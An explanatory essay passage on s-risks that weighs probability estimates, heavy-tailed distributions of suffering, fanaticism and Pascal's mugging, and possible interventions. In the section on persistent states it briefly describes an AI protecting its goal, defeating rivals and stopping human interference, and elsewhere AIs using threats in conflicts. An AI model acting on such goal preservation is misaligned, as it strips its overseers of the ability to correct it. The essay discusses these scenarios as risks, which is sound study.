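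Daniel argues that the only technologies s-risks require are superintelligent AI and artificial sentience, which people who worry about AI already take seriously. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who fears extinction from AI but not s-risks. But losing control of AI would lead to an s-risk only if further conditions held, which lowers the probability. If an uncontrolled AI had a 50% chance of creating minds able to suffer, and those minds had a 50% chance of suffering terribly, s-risks from that source would be a quarter as likely as losing control. S-risks that arise under human control would add to this. Daniel's conclusion could be right, but he doesn't estimate how likely these conditions are.

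Gloor's figure is the easiest to misread, because it doesn't separate futures that contain s-risks from those that merely fall far short of the best. If his two groups covered every future in which humanity settles space, 1 in 41, or 2.4%, would be near-ideal, and many of the other 97.6% would contain no s-risk. Gloor also considers futures with vast suffering and almost no happiness very rare. He later told a reader that extremely good outcomes seem a lot more likely than extremely bad ones, because people would aim for the good ones, while the worst would require things to go wrong in very specific ways.

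Gloor first guessed that near-ideal futures are about 100 times less likely than the others, then changed this to 40 times because some people are more optimistic. He is one of the few writers who have said what would change their minds. His estimate of the probability of utopia could rise to as much as 10% if, for example, many countries banned factory farming, or a leading country restricted certain algorithms for fear of needlessly creating sentient minds.

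### The case for optimism

Optimists about humanity's future rely on the tendency of agents to seek happiness, which is also a reason to think s-risks may stay unlikely. 80,000 Hours mentions that there could be strong incentives to prevent them. Technology should also make harm easier to avoid. Human health and life satisfaction have improved, and cultivated meat might one day end the demand for farmed animals. DiGiovanni considers it possible that, if no s-risk occurs, future people will eliminate severe suffering without any special effort from us.

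The main reply is that agents avoid their own suffering much more reliably than the suffering of others, as factory farming shows. 80,000 Hours adds that it is unclear whether life has improved continually over history.

Technology prevents suffering only if avoiding it costs less than the people in charge are willing to pay. Suppose digital workers that can't suffer cost 2% more than ones that can, and buyers will pay only 1% extra for them. Buyers will then choose workers that suffer. If research lowers the extra cost to 0.5%, most buyers will switch, unless competition has meanwhile reduced what they can afford to pay. Such costs often fall, which is a reason for optimism about suffering caused by indifference. But better technology only gives more power to rulers who want their victims to suffer and to agents who use suffering as a threat.

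### Whether pain and pleasure cost the same

How large an s-risk could become depends partly on how much suffering a given amount of energy can produce. Carl Shulman examined this in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). The Sun emits many times more energy than life on Earth uses, and only a small part of the energy life uses powers nervous systems. Advanced technology could therefore produce far more pleasure or pain than biology does. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry credits Shulman with the terms "hedonium", for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and "dolorium", for resources arranged to produce as much pain as possible.

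Shulman argued that a joule of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. In humans, the worst agony seems much stronger than the greatest joy, but evolution could explain this difference. A fatal injury ends an animal's chances of reproducing, while a good meal improves them only slightly, so intense pain was more useful than intense pleasure. Designed minds wouldn't need to have the same imbalance.

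In a 2017 reply, Knutsson doesn't dispute that beings could be created that feel more pleasure and pain than humans can. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether the extremes of pleasure and pain are equally intense. If people mainly act to satisfy needs that bother them, there may be nothing better than complete contentment, and suffering would have no equally intense opposite. This is a view about what pleasure is, so building better minds wouldn't necessarily settle whether it's correct.

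Whether the future contains more happiness or more suffering could depend on how much energy each takes to produce. Suppose a civilisation spends 1% of its energy on minds designed for happiness, while a hostile faction spends 0.01% on minds designed for suffering. If a unit of pain takes as much energy as a unit of pleasure, there is a hundred times as much happiness as suffering. If it takes a thousandth as much, there is ten times as much suffering as happiness. The energy required matters most for suffering caused by cruelty or threats. Suffering that arises as a by-product of work or research will probably be much less concentrated than the pain or pleasure in minds designed to feel them, because the designers are spending the energy on something else.

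If equally strong pain and pleasure take the same energy, designers could also have a reason to use some pain. Suppose a worker program has to learn the difference between poor, average and good results, and stronger feelings take more energy. Feelings of +1, +2 and +3 would work, but so would −1, 0 and +1, because the steps are the same size. If each result occurs equally often, the version with pain uses a third of the energy. In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, an article on Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik asks whether artificial minds could run on "gradients of bliss", with no feelings below zero. He says he is still very confused about the question, but even if such minds are possible, he doubts that our robot descendants would build them out of altruism.

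### Biases in both directions

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Because there are no past examples of s-risks, Daniel expects people to underestimate them unless they are careful. Gloor adds that people underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. Some also give lower odds to anything that resembles science fiction. One participant in Caviola and Saad's survey did so deliberately, because a trillion digital minds sounded crazy to them. Another worried about the effect of gradual progress, since people now dismiss systems that they might have considered conscious if those systems had appeared suddenly five or ten years earlier.

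Other biases push estimates up. A detailed story often feels more plausible than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely to be true. Greta's imprisonment is easy to picture, but Daniel himself says it is virtually certain not to happen. People who study s-risks probably chose the subject because they already found the danger credible, and they spend more time looking for new ways s-risks could happen than for reasons each one wouldn't.

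Splitting a route into conditions can introduce errors. Leaving out a necessary condition makes the result too high, and overlooking an entire route makes the total too low. The number of conditions can also skew the result. Someone who tends to say "80%" for every condition will give a route with four conditions a 41% chance, but if they split each condition in two, the same route drops to 17%. One way to catch this is to estimate the route again with different conditions and see whether the answer changes.

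## Checking whether the worst outcomes should get the most attention

Whatever the probability of s-risks, someone who wants less future suffering could instead try to end familiar kinds, such as disease, poverty and the misery of farmed animals, in all the futures where life goes on much as it does now. Anyone who prefers to work on s-risks needs a reason to think this would prevent more suffering.

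Gloor compares four futures of equal length. In "business as usual", life stays on Earth and continues as it is today, with factory farms open and most wild animals dying young. In "astronomical suffering", a civilisation that has settled space contains vast numbers of minds. Of these, 90% suffer at medium intensity and 10% suffer strongly or unbearably, and there is almost no happiness. A "small paradise" is an Earth where nobody suffers and everyone is happier than people can be today. An "astronomical paradise" is the same, but spread across many galaxies.

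Gloor gives the first two futures a probability of 10% each. Suppose business as usual contains 1 unit of suffering and astronomical suffering contains 1 million. A project that turned every business-as-usual future into a small paradise would remove 0.1 units of expected suffering. A project that moved one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to business as usual would remove about 10,000 units, which is 100,000 times as much. The second project would match the first if it moved a probability of just one in ten million.

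The conclusion holds even if astronomical suffering is much less likely. At a probability of one in a million, it would still account for 1 unit of expected suffering, ten times as much as business as usual. The conclusion is more sensitive to how bad the terrible future would be. If that future were only 11 times as bad as today's world, shifting one percentage point of probability from it to business as usual would achieve no more than abolishing suffering in all the ordinary futures.

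Adding happiness to the comparison shows where people with different values disagree. Suppose business as usual also contains 1 unit of happiness, the small paradise 10 and the astronomical paradise 1 million. The table shows the value of moving one percentage point of probability between outcomes.

| From | To | Equal weight | Suffering counts ten times as much | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
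| Astronomical suffering | Business as usual | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Business as usual | Small paradise | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Small paradise | Astronomical paradise | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

The values in the middle row are tiny in every column. Improving ordinary futures ranks last on the first two views. Someone who counts only suffering ranks it far below avoiding the worst future but above enlarging a paradise, which is worth nothing to them. With equal weight, avoiding the worst future and securing the best one are worth the same, so the choice between them depends on which is easier to influence.

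However, Gloor doesn't expect the future to look like any of the four. He considers the two astronomical ones rare and thinks today's conditions are unlikely to last. He also thinks a small paradise would be unstable, because the technology needed to preserve it for millions of years could also make it astronomically large. Realistic futures can fall anywhere between 1 unit and 1 million, so comparing the two ends can't show how much of the expected suffering lies in the very worst futures and how much in futures that are merely bad.

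### How concentrated expected suffering is

In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann proposes ranking all possible futures from worst to best and working out what share of expected suffering comes from the worst 1%, 5% or 10% of the probability distribution. He suggests that extremes could be said to dominate if the worst 1% accounts for more than half of expected suffering, or the worst 5% for more than 80%.

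He also uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If *L*(*p*) is the share of expected suffering in the worst fraction *p* of futures, the coefficient is twice the average of *L*(*p*) over all fractions from 0 to 1, minus 1. If every future contains the same amount of suffering, the coefficient is 0. If all the suffering is spread equally over a tenth of futures, it is 0.9, and it approaches 1 as that fraction shrinks. Baumann suggests taking 0.75 as a sign that extreme outcomes dominate. For comparison, he puts the coefficient for global income at 0.61 to 0.68.

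The coefficient depends on the type of distribution:

- **Exponential:** the chance of exceeding a given level falls by the same factor with each added unit of suffering. The coefficient is always 0.5.
- **Log-normal:** the logarithm of suffering follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, as happens when many independent factors multiply together. The coefficient is erf(*σ*/2), where erf is a standard function for areas under a bell curve.
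- **Pareto:** the chance of exceeding a high level *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*<sup>*α*</sup>, so very large values are much less rare. The coefficient is 1/(2*α* − 1) for values of *α* above 1.

For a log-normal distribution, the share from the worst 1% is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of *σ* − 2.33. With *σ* = 2, that is the area to the left of −0.33, or 37%. For a Pareto distribution, the share is 0.01 raised to the power 1 − 1/*α*. With *α* = 1.1, the power is 0.091 and the share is 66%.

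| Distribution | Gini coefficient | Share held by the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.50 | 6% |
| Log-normal, *σ* = 1 | 0.52 | 9% |
| Pareto, *α* = 1.5 | 0.50 | 22% |
| Log-normal, *σ* = 2 | 0.84 | 37% |
| Pareto, *α* = 1.1 | 0.83 | 66% |

The first three distributions have nearly the same Gini coefficient, but the worst 1% accounts for almost four times as large a share of the total in the third as in the first. The last two pass Baumann's test of a Gini coefficient of 0.75, but only the Pareto distribution passes his test that the worst 1% should account for more than half of the total. The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole range, so someone deciding how much effort to put into the worst cases should look at the share those cases account for.

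Baumann finds it plausible that future suffering is a product of many factors, such as how well powerful groups cooperate and what they value, which would make it roughly log-normal. How concentrated the suffering is in the worst cases would then depend on *σ*. He prefers to rank states of the world by their expected suffering, because uncertainty about things like the size of the universe can by itself make final outcomes look very unequal. Suppose hostile and cooperative worlds are equally likely, and a catastrophe has a 1% chance in a hostile world and a 0.1% chance in a cooperative one. About one final outcome in 180 would then contain all the suffering, but expected suffering would be only ten times as high in the hostile world as in the cooperative one.

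He isn't sure that expected suffering varies between states by more than six orders of magnitude, though even six would be a lot. If the middle 99.7% of states span six orders, *σ* is about 2.3 and the worst 1% of states account for about half of expected suffering. If only the middle 95% span six orders, *σ* is about 3.5 and the worst 1% account for 88%. If the middle 99.7% span three orders, the worst 1% account for 12%.

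The factors may not be independent either. Four factors that each have a *σ* of 1 give a combined *σ* of 2 if they are independent, but 3.2 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The worst 1%'s share then rises from 37% to 80%. Cruel values and failures to cooperate could well be correlated, so a model with independent factors probably understates the concentration.

Baumann looks for evidence in other kinds of harm. Studies of war suggest that deaths per war follow a Pareto distribution, and researchers often model damage from natural disasters with similarly heavy tails. It therefore seems sensible to put a lot of effort into preventing the worst wars and disasters, although people don't usually take this to extremes. Hardly anyone prepares for an earthquake that kills half the population, and police forces spend much, but not all, of their budgets on the worst crimes. Present suffering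 gives less support to a focus on extremes. Baumann considers it unclear whether factory farming is by far the largest source of present suffering, as some people think, once industrial fishing, insect farming and accidental harm to animals are included.

These comparisons are loose because a distribution of past wars describes how often wars of each size occur, whereas the question about the future concerns one outcome that nobody can repeat. Gloor points out that a long run of good luck is weak evidence when harms follow a power law (the pattern in a Pareto tail), because the rarest events cause most of the damage. We can infer little about how bad a third world war would be from the fact that none has happened so far.

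Baumann concludes that a significant part of resources should go to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. This is reasonable given the evidence, but his analysis doesn't determine the split, because under plausible values of *σ* the worst 1% of outcomes could contain anywhere from about a tenth to nearly nine tenths of the suffering. He adds that the worst futures may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent there, in which case effort should go to other futures even if the worst ones contain most of the suffering.

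### Why a heavy tail doesn't single out a few scenarios

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* argues that heavy tails don't imply that work on suffering should focus on a few rare scenarios, though people sometimes infer this. In the United States in 2019, the top 1% of earners received about 6% of all income, and the top 20% received about half. Wealth was more concentrated, with the richest 1% owning 35% in 2007 and the next 4% owning 27%. The income figures are close to an exponential distribution, and the wealth figures are close to a log-normal distribution with *σ* = 2. If future suffering were distributed like American wealth, one could safely ignore the mildest 60% of futures, which would hold less than 5% of the total, but not all the futures outside the worst 1%.

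The worst 1% may also be a varied group. The richest 1% of Americans, for example, are more than three million people who made their money in many industries. Word frequencies are even more skewed than wealth. In a standard collection of American English, 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, account for half of the words used. If suffering were similarly concentrated in 135 sources, a programme to prevent them would still need a broad focus.

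The size of a source also doesn't show how much effort can reduce it. Suppose three of a hundred sources account for 60% of expected suffering. A narrow programme that reduces those three by 1% removes 0.6% of the total. A broad programme that reduces them by 0.5% and the other 97 by 1% removes 0.7%. The Center says that building a movement of people who want to reduce suffering could work across many sources and find easy improvements in each. It adds that our current list of the worst sources may be wrong, so a narrow programme could direct all its effort at the wrong ones.

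This is a good reply to the claim that a few scenarios deserve nearly all the attention, but it is weaker against a general focus on very bad futures. If the top three sources in the example accounted for 95% of expected suffering, the narrow programme would remove 0.95% of the total and the broad one only 0.53%. The more concentrated suffering is, the closer broad work has to come to matching narrow work on the worst sources, and the Center claims only that it may do so. The reply also switches between sources of suffering and scenarios, which Baumann separates. A single terrible future, such as one under a cruel and permanent regime, could contain many sources of suffering, and making that regime less likely could address all of them.

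Gloor's comparison is therefore still a reason to pay little attention to futures with relatively little suffering, but not to focus on a single scenario for how things go wrong. In a footnote crediting Vinding, Baumann similarly argues that someone can believe the worst outcomes matter most and still prefer robust strategies, because the worst outcome may come about in a way nobody has thought of.

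### Pascal's mugging and the case for a threshold

If a vast harm can outweigh a low probability, how low can the probability go? In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $100 and promises to pay back $1 quadrillion tomorrow. If the victim thinks the promise has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, the expected payment is $1,000, so by expected value the victim should hand over the money. If the victim assigns a lower probability, the stranger can promise a larger sum. The same argument works with a threat to torture an astronomical number of beings, which makes it uncomfortable for anyone whose priorities depend on unlikely but vast suffering.

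Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This blocks the mugger's argument, but it requires a threshold for "very small". In the eighteenth century, Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly a 56-year-old's chance of dying on a given day, which most people ignore. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Monton himself suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion and thinks reasonable people can set different thresholds.

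A threshold for single outcomes is arbitrary, but a more serious problem is that it can exclude every possible outcome of a good bet. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number. If the large number is 20,000, each result has a probability of about 1 in 20,000, which is below Buffon's threshold. Someone who ignored every such result would see no reason to play, although the game pays about $10,000 on average and the player almost never loses money.

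Whether a risk counts can also depend on how people describe it. The probability of extinction from an asteroid on a particular day in 2055 is below any ordinary threshold, while the probability of extinction from any cause this century is above it. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists this among the problems with ignoring unlikely possibilities, along with indifference to changes below the threshold. Someone using Buffon's threshold would see no benefit in lowering the probability of an s-risk from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in a million, and would give the risk no more weight if the suffering at stake became a thousand times worse.

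A better version, called tail discounting, ignores the very best and worst outcomes up to a fixed total probability. This handles Pruss's game well, since ignoring a small probability at each end hardly changes the game's value. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, tail discounting also leaves the case for preventing extinction intact, because extinction falls somewhere in the middle, with meaningful chances of both better and worse outcomes.

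S-risks lack that protection because they lie at the bad end. How much expected suffering tail discounting would remove depends on the distribution. Ignoring the worst 1 in 10,000 futures removes 43% of it under the Pareto distribution with *α* = 1.1, but only 4% under the log-normal distribution with *σ* = 2. With Monton's threshold, the figures are 4% and practically nothing. A threshold therefore most weakens the case for focusing on extremes under the distributions where that case is strongest.

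Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes between low chances that everyone can calculate, such as the odds of winning a lottery, and low credences, which reflect a person's uncertainty about what the world is like. Someone might accept the lottery odds but round a one-in-a-trillion credence down to zero, because nobody can judge their own uncertainty that precisely. This is the more relevant reason for caution about s-risks, since their probabilities are all credences. It also applies to Pascal's mugger, who offers no new evidence when he raises the stakes.

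### Following expected value to the end

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold is meant to avoid fanaticism, the view that a large enough benefit is better than a given certain one, however unlikely the larger benefit is. Wilkinson (2022) defends fanaticism in *In defence of fanaticism*. Wilkinson grants that the view is very counterintuitive but distrusts the intuition because people can misjudge low probabilities. In experiments, some people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss, and jurors gave fingerprint evidence the same weight whether its chance of being a false match was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

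One of Wilkinson's arguments, which goes back to Beckstead, works like the chain of pains used against thresholds for suffering. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better than saving one life for certain. Multiplying the probability by 0.999999 again, in exchange for vastly more lives, seems better still. After about 9.2 million such steps, the probability is below 1 in 10,000, and if each gamble is better than the previous one, the last is better than saving one life for certain. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to refuse one of the trades, however many lives it adds.

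Wilkinson thinks that refusing to prioritize tiny chances of preventing enormous harms has worse implications than it first seems. If people ignored chances below 1 in 10,000, a project with a chance just above that of preventing one headache would beat a project with a chance just below it of preventing agony throughout a galaxy. People can avoid such jumps by putting a ceiling on how much an outcome can matter, but then their choices depend on events they can't affect, and they might have to find out how much people suffered in ancient Egypt before choosing. Suppose *S* units of suffering have a badness of *S*/(*S* + 1,000), which never reaches 1, and someone can prevent either a certain harm of 10 units or a 1% risk of 2,000. If there is no other suffering, preventing the certain harm is better. If 100,000 units have already occurred, preventing the risk is about twice as good.

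Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* presents the problem as a choice between three unattractive options. The first is recklessness, which is close to Wilkinson's fanaticism. The second is timidity, which means sometimes refusing to accept a slightly lower probability of success in return for vastly greater value. The third is giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Recklessness and timidity have counterparts for bad outcomes, where being reckless means accepting a certain harm to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one.

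Monton's main defence of thresholds is that a person lives only once. Maximising expected value works best on average over many gambles, but nobody lives long enough to take enough one-in-a-trillion gambles to expect to win one. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so the gambles average out across them. This answer applies better to malaria nets than to s-risks. Thousands of donors who try to prevent the same s-risk are all betting on whether the long-term future will contain it, so their gambles don't average out.

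These arguments show that every known alternative to fanaticism also has strange consequences. But a fanatic's priorities could depend entirely on whether a probability is one in a trillion or one in a quintillion, and the arguments don't show that anyone can tell the two apart.

### A future without an expected value

Even people who accept fanaticism need the future to have an expected value, and *The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that it may not have one. An invented gamble called the Pasadena game shows how a gamble can lack an expected value. It pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, −4 with probability 1/16, and so on. Multiplying each payment by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... Added in that order, the terms approach 0.69. Taking two positive terms for every negative one gives 1.04, and other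 orders can give any total. Nothing about the game makes one order the right one, so it has no expected value, even though every payment is finite.

Wilkinson's model of the real future has the same defect. Humanity spreads into clusters of settlements so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others. Each cluster founds new ones at least as fast as clusters die out, and the average year of life in them may turn out to be good or bad. In Wilkinson's simplified curve for total value, quadrupling the amount only halves the chance of reaching it. Futures with between 4 and 16 units of value therefore contribute twice as much to the expected value as those with between 1 and 4, and each further fourfold range doubles the contribution again. The good futures add up to infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, and there is no meaningful way to subtract one from the other. For someone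 who counts only suffering, the expected total is infinite whatever anyone does, so it can't guide decisions either.

Endless growth may be physically impossible, but Wilkinson considers it overconfident to be certain of this, and any probability above zero that the model is right leaves the whole future without an expected value. So the problem arises only for people who refuse to ignore small probabilities. Tail discounting would restore a finite answer, but halving the ignored probability would roughly double the total on each side.

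Another response is to count very large amounts of value at less than their full size, for example by taking square roots. This would weaken the focus on extremes but not end it. In Gloor's comparison, a future a million times as bad as today's would count as a thousand times as bad. Reducing its probability by one percentage point would then be worth about 100 times as much as abolishing suffering in the ordinary futures, instead of 100,000 times.

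Wilkinson prefers to give extreme outcomes full weight and extend expected value theory. The method is to cut an equal, tiny probability off both ends of the distribution, calculate the expected value of what remains, and see what that value approaches as the cut shrinks to zero. If good futures are more likely than bad ones, even a slight increase in humanity's chance of survival is then better than any finite benefit today. If bad futures are more likely, that increase is worse than any finite harm. In both cases, making life more likely to be good if humanity survives is better than any finite benefit. On this theory, someone unsure whether the future will be good has a better reason to improve it than to make survival more likely, though the theory is new and controversial. The 2026 journal version of the paper claims only that the evidence "plausibly" supports a problematic distribution.

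### Whether s-risks are too unlikely to count

Most people who worry about s-risks think the probabilities are far higher than one in a trillion. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that they are too high to ignore because s-risks could come about in many ways, most of which resemble past causes of mass suffering, and because both technology and population may grow enormously. But the Center doesn't give a probability or a threshold below which risks can be ignored, so evaluating the claim requires numbers from elsewhere.

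Baumann's lower bound of 1 in 1,000 is ten times Buffon's threshold and about two trillion times Monton's. If the bound is right, s-risks pass every threshold mentioned here, but it is only one person's judgement. The Center's argument that there are many routes to an s-risk adds less support than it seems to. Ten routes with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each give a total of at most 1 in 10,000, which barely reaches Buffon's threshold, and ten routes at one in a trillion each would fall far short of it. The number of routes therefore matters only if some of them are reasonably likely, and the resemblance to factory farming or war is better evidence of that than the length of the list. It is very hard to deny that s-risks pass Monton's threshold, but the same is true of almost any disaster one can describe.

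A donor's chance of making a difference is much smaller than the risk. In a calculation for AI safety, Kosonen assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction within a century and that $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk. The same calculation applies to an s-risk at Baumann's lower bound, if money reduces that risk equally well.

| What has to happen | Probability | Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion |
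|---|---|---|---|---|
| The s-risk comes about | 1 in 1,000 | Above | Above | Above |
| $1 billion of work prevents it | 1 in 100,000 | Below | Above | Above |
| A $10,000 donation prevents it | 1 in 10 billion | Below | Below | Above |

Someone could therefore accept that s-risks are likely enough to take seriously and still ignore their own chance of preventing one. Kosonen objects that this reasoning fails when many people act together. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and 100,000 people can each launch a cheap missile with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it. Under Buffon's threshold, nobody should launch one, although launching them all would almost certainly save the Earth. She thinks it is plausible that people should consider what the whole group can achieve.

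A commenter on the summary replies that someone who judges acts only by their effects on welfare has no reason to do so, because other people's choices aren't up to them and their own missile still makes a difference of at most 1 in 20,000. The reply is consistent, but it counts against much more than work on the far future. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it hard to construct a view that rules out mainstream longtermist projects but not voting or fastening a seatbelt. He doesn't conclude that every probability, however small, is worth acting on, and he calls it naive to insist on preventing extinction at odds of one in a quadrillion.

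The dispute matters less to a foundation that controls the whole $1 billion, since it can treat its grants as a single decision with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A person giving $10,000 has to decide whether to treat the donation as a separate gamble or as part of a larger effort. This choice doesn't change the expected value, because 100,000 such donations, each with a 1 in 10 billion chance, add up to the same 1 in 100,000.

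## Judging whether suffering risks can be reduced

Those odds assume that $1 billion would remove 1% of an s-risk, a figure taken from a calculation about AI safety. Nobody has measured how much of an s-risk any amount of money would remove. A trial is impossible because the outcome is decades or centuries away and will happen only once. People can only judge whether each step in how a project would work is plausible.

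### Three tests

A project has to change something that could go either way, the change has to last, and it has to be for the better. DiGiovanni takes the first two conditions, contingency and persistence, from MacAskill. The third matters because a project can meet the first two and still make things worse.

A project fails the first test if the same thing would have happened without it. Suppose a charity pays for research on how to design digital workers that can't suffer, and companies would have found the same design a year later for commercial reasons. Unless having the design a year earlier changes what happens later, the charity has achieved nothing. A law protecting digital minds fails the second test if a later government repeals it before anyone can build such minds.

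Most attempts to influence the far future seem likely to fail the second test. Baumann points out that later decisions will probably change most of what we can affect now, and that later people may be in a much better position to solve the problem. Also, if a million times as many people help shape the future, a million times as much may be at stake, but each person has a millionth of the influence, so the two cancel out. He replies that generations don't have equal influence, because we can affect everyone who comes after us but they can't affect us. Today's small population may therefore be unusually influential if a huge civilisation follows.

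### What persistent states solve

Persistent states are the main reason to think a change made now could last. An ordinary social change would have to survive for about ten centuries to influence the year 3000. If it has a 30% chance of being undone each century, its chance of lasting that long is under 3%. But suppose the world enters a persistent state within a few decades, and that state has only a 1% chance of ending each century. A change that helped determine which state the world entered would then have about a 90% chance of still mattering in the year 3000.

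An AI with a stable goal is the most discussed candidate for starting a persistent state. DiGiovanni explains that an agent which judges plans by its present goal has a reason to protect that goal, since a successor with a different goal would do worse at achieving it. An AI that could defeat its rivals, protect its goal and stop humans from interfering could therefore begin a persistent state. People who wanted to influence that state would need to affect the AI's development, but they wouldn't need to predict everything that happened afterwards.

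This answers only part of the cluelessness objection, because one still has to know which state is better. A world run by a single AI has no wars between AIs, but nobody can correct that AI if it is cruel or indifferent. In a world with many competing AIs, others might be able to correct a cruel or indifferent one, but the AIs could go to war. DiGiovanni also warns that the world might drift towards an s-risk gradually, with no single event to prevent.

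### Preventing destructive conflict between AI systems

Two AIs can end up in a destructive conflict even if both would prefer a deal. Suppose they must divide 100 units of resources. One insists on equal shares and refuses less than 50. The other thinks shares should reflect what each side contributed and refuses less than 70, so no division satisfies both. Researchers in cooperative AI look for ways to design systems that avoid such failures, for example by giving them compatible standards of fairness or ways to reveal their strength and intentions. If developers adopted these designs before AIs became very powerful, fewer conflicts would escalate to one side creating suffering to pressure the other.

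One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it cares about as much as what it really wants to protect. For example, an AI that cares about digital minds might be trained to care just as much about keeping a worthless metal sphere intact. An enemy could then threaten to break the sphere instead of threatening to torture anyone. If the AI didn't give in and the enemy carried out the threat, only the sphere would be harmed. Researchers call this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change in how agents negotiate that leaves every side better off.

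The evidence for this approach is mostly theoretical. The studies DiGiovanni cites date from 2022 or earlier, before today's AI agents, and many concern idealised agents that follow game theory. They show that some conflicts are avoidable in principle, but not that developers will use the methods or that an AI will keep a surrogate goal once it can modify itself.

The work seems fairly likely to pass the first test, because DiGiovanni considers it neglected even compared with other research on AI safety. But companies may solve part of the problem anyway, since customers won't want an AI that ruins negotiations. Cooperation between companies could also help, because systems they train separately may have incompatible standards for bargaining, and a race to build the first general AI gives each company a reason to skip precautions against unlikely disasters.

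Work to prevent conflict involving AIs can backfire. A method that lets an AI prove it will keep a promise may also let it prove it will carry out a threat. An AI that makes concessions to avoid conflict may attract more threats. AIs that become very good at cooperating with each other could do so at the expense of humans or animals.

### Keeping malevolent people from power

An AI that follows instructions perfectly would be dangerous if someone who enjoys cruelty controlled it. One way to prevent this is to strengthen democratic institutions, which makes it harder for such people to gain or keep power. Another is to make AI companies more secure against hackers and to stop anyone inside them from controlling a powerful system alone. These measures matter most when someone could use AI to make their rule permanent.

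History provides good evidence that cruel leaders cause enormous suffering. DiGiovanni suggests that stopping malevolent people may be easier than influencing AIs, because human behaviour is easier to model. But there is much less evidence that a particular safeguard would keep such people out of power. Skilled manipulators may also be good at passing interviews and personality tests.

Many people who have never heard of s-risks already work on democracy and computer security. An extra project in these areas is therefore less likely to change the outcome, but their interest also suggests that the project would be useful even if prioritizing s-risks turned out to be a mistake.

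Safeguards can help the wrong people. Strong security makes an AI harder to steal, but it also makes a malevolent executive who already controls the company harder to stop. A government could use a test for dangerous personalities to exclude its opponents. Rules that divide power among several people who can watch each other seem safer than rules that try to identify one trustworthy person.

### Widening moral concern

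If the people or AIs in charge cared about animals and digital minds, they would be less likely to let these beings suffer for convenience. Campaigners could change public opinion, then law, and eventually the values that developers give to AIs. DiGiovanni notes that where political systems encourage compromise, even a small group that cares about powerless beings could prevent a large share of this suffering.

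The best evidence that suffering risks can be reduced is that moral concern has expanded to people and animals that earlier generations ignored. But factory farming grew during the same period, which suggests that concern may not change behaviour when cruelty is profitable. It is also unclear whether new attitudes would last. An AI could lock in today's values, but otherwise public opinion can move back.

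It is hard to tell whether promoting concern for digital minds would reduce suffering, because people who come to value digital minds may want to create more of them. Suppose a campaign cuts the share of digital minds that suffer severely from 10% to 2%, but also leads people to create ten times as many. The number that suffer severely then doubles. A campaign that only persuaded people to avoid causing suffering would carry less of this risk than one that praised the value of digital life.

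Campaigns can also provoke opposing campaigns. In DiGiovanni's example, one group lobbies against space exploration because it wants to reduce suffering, while another lobbies for exploration because it wants to build a great civilisation. If their efforts cancel out, both would have done better to agree on exploration with safeguards. For similar reasons, he favours arguments that open-minded people with other values would welcome. People who carelessly adopt a suffering-focused view might also act on a poor understanding of the world when trying to reduce as much suffering as they think they can.

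### Building capacity for later actors

Someone who doubts all these predictions can save money, study the conditions that make s-risks more likely, or train researchers, and leave the choice of project to people who will know more. Baumann calls saving and investing a particularly robust strategy. At a real return of 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $4.3 million in 30 years. He also says influence may be easier to build over a long period, because existing systems can be too rigid to change quickly.

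The money is useful only if the opportunity still exists when someone spends it. If there is a 5% chance each year that a lock-in makes all later work pointless, the risk cancels out the 5% return. Waiting can still be worthwhile because of what people learn in the meantime, since a project that does twice as much good per dollar is worth some risk of being too late.

Doing more research and saving money also has risks, though they seem smaller than the risk of pushing the wrong change through quickly. Capacity may end up with people who won't use it well, since a foundation's later trustees may care about something else and a movement can attract people who want its money or influence. Saving can delay a project that needs to happen now. Detailed research on how to cause vast suffering could give ideas to someone who wants to cause it.

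### Aligning AI with human intentions

Aligning an AI, which means getting it to pursue what its designers or users want, could greatly reduce s-risks. An AI with an arbitrary goal might create suffering minds whenever they were slightly useful, while an AI that shared human concern for suffering would look for other methods. DiGiovanni adds that an unaligned AI might be especially willing to start conflicts, and that solving alignment would give people more time to decide how to approach space settlement.

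Aligning AI with human intentions could still lead to suffering, because people can be indifferent or cruel. An aligned AI would do what a dictator wanted, or help a civilisation fill other planets with life without protecting that life from suffering. An unaligned rival could also threaten to harm what the aligned AI values.

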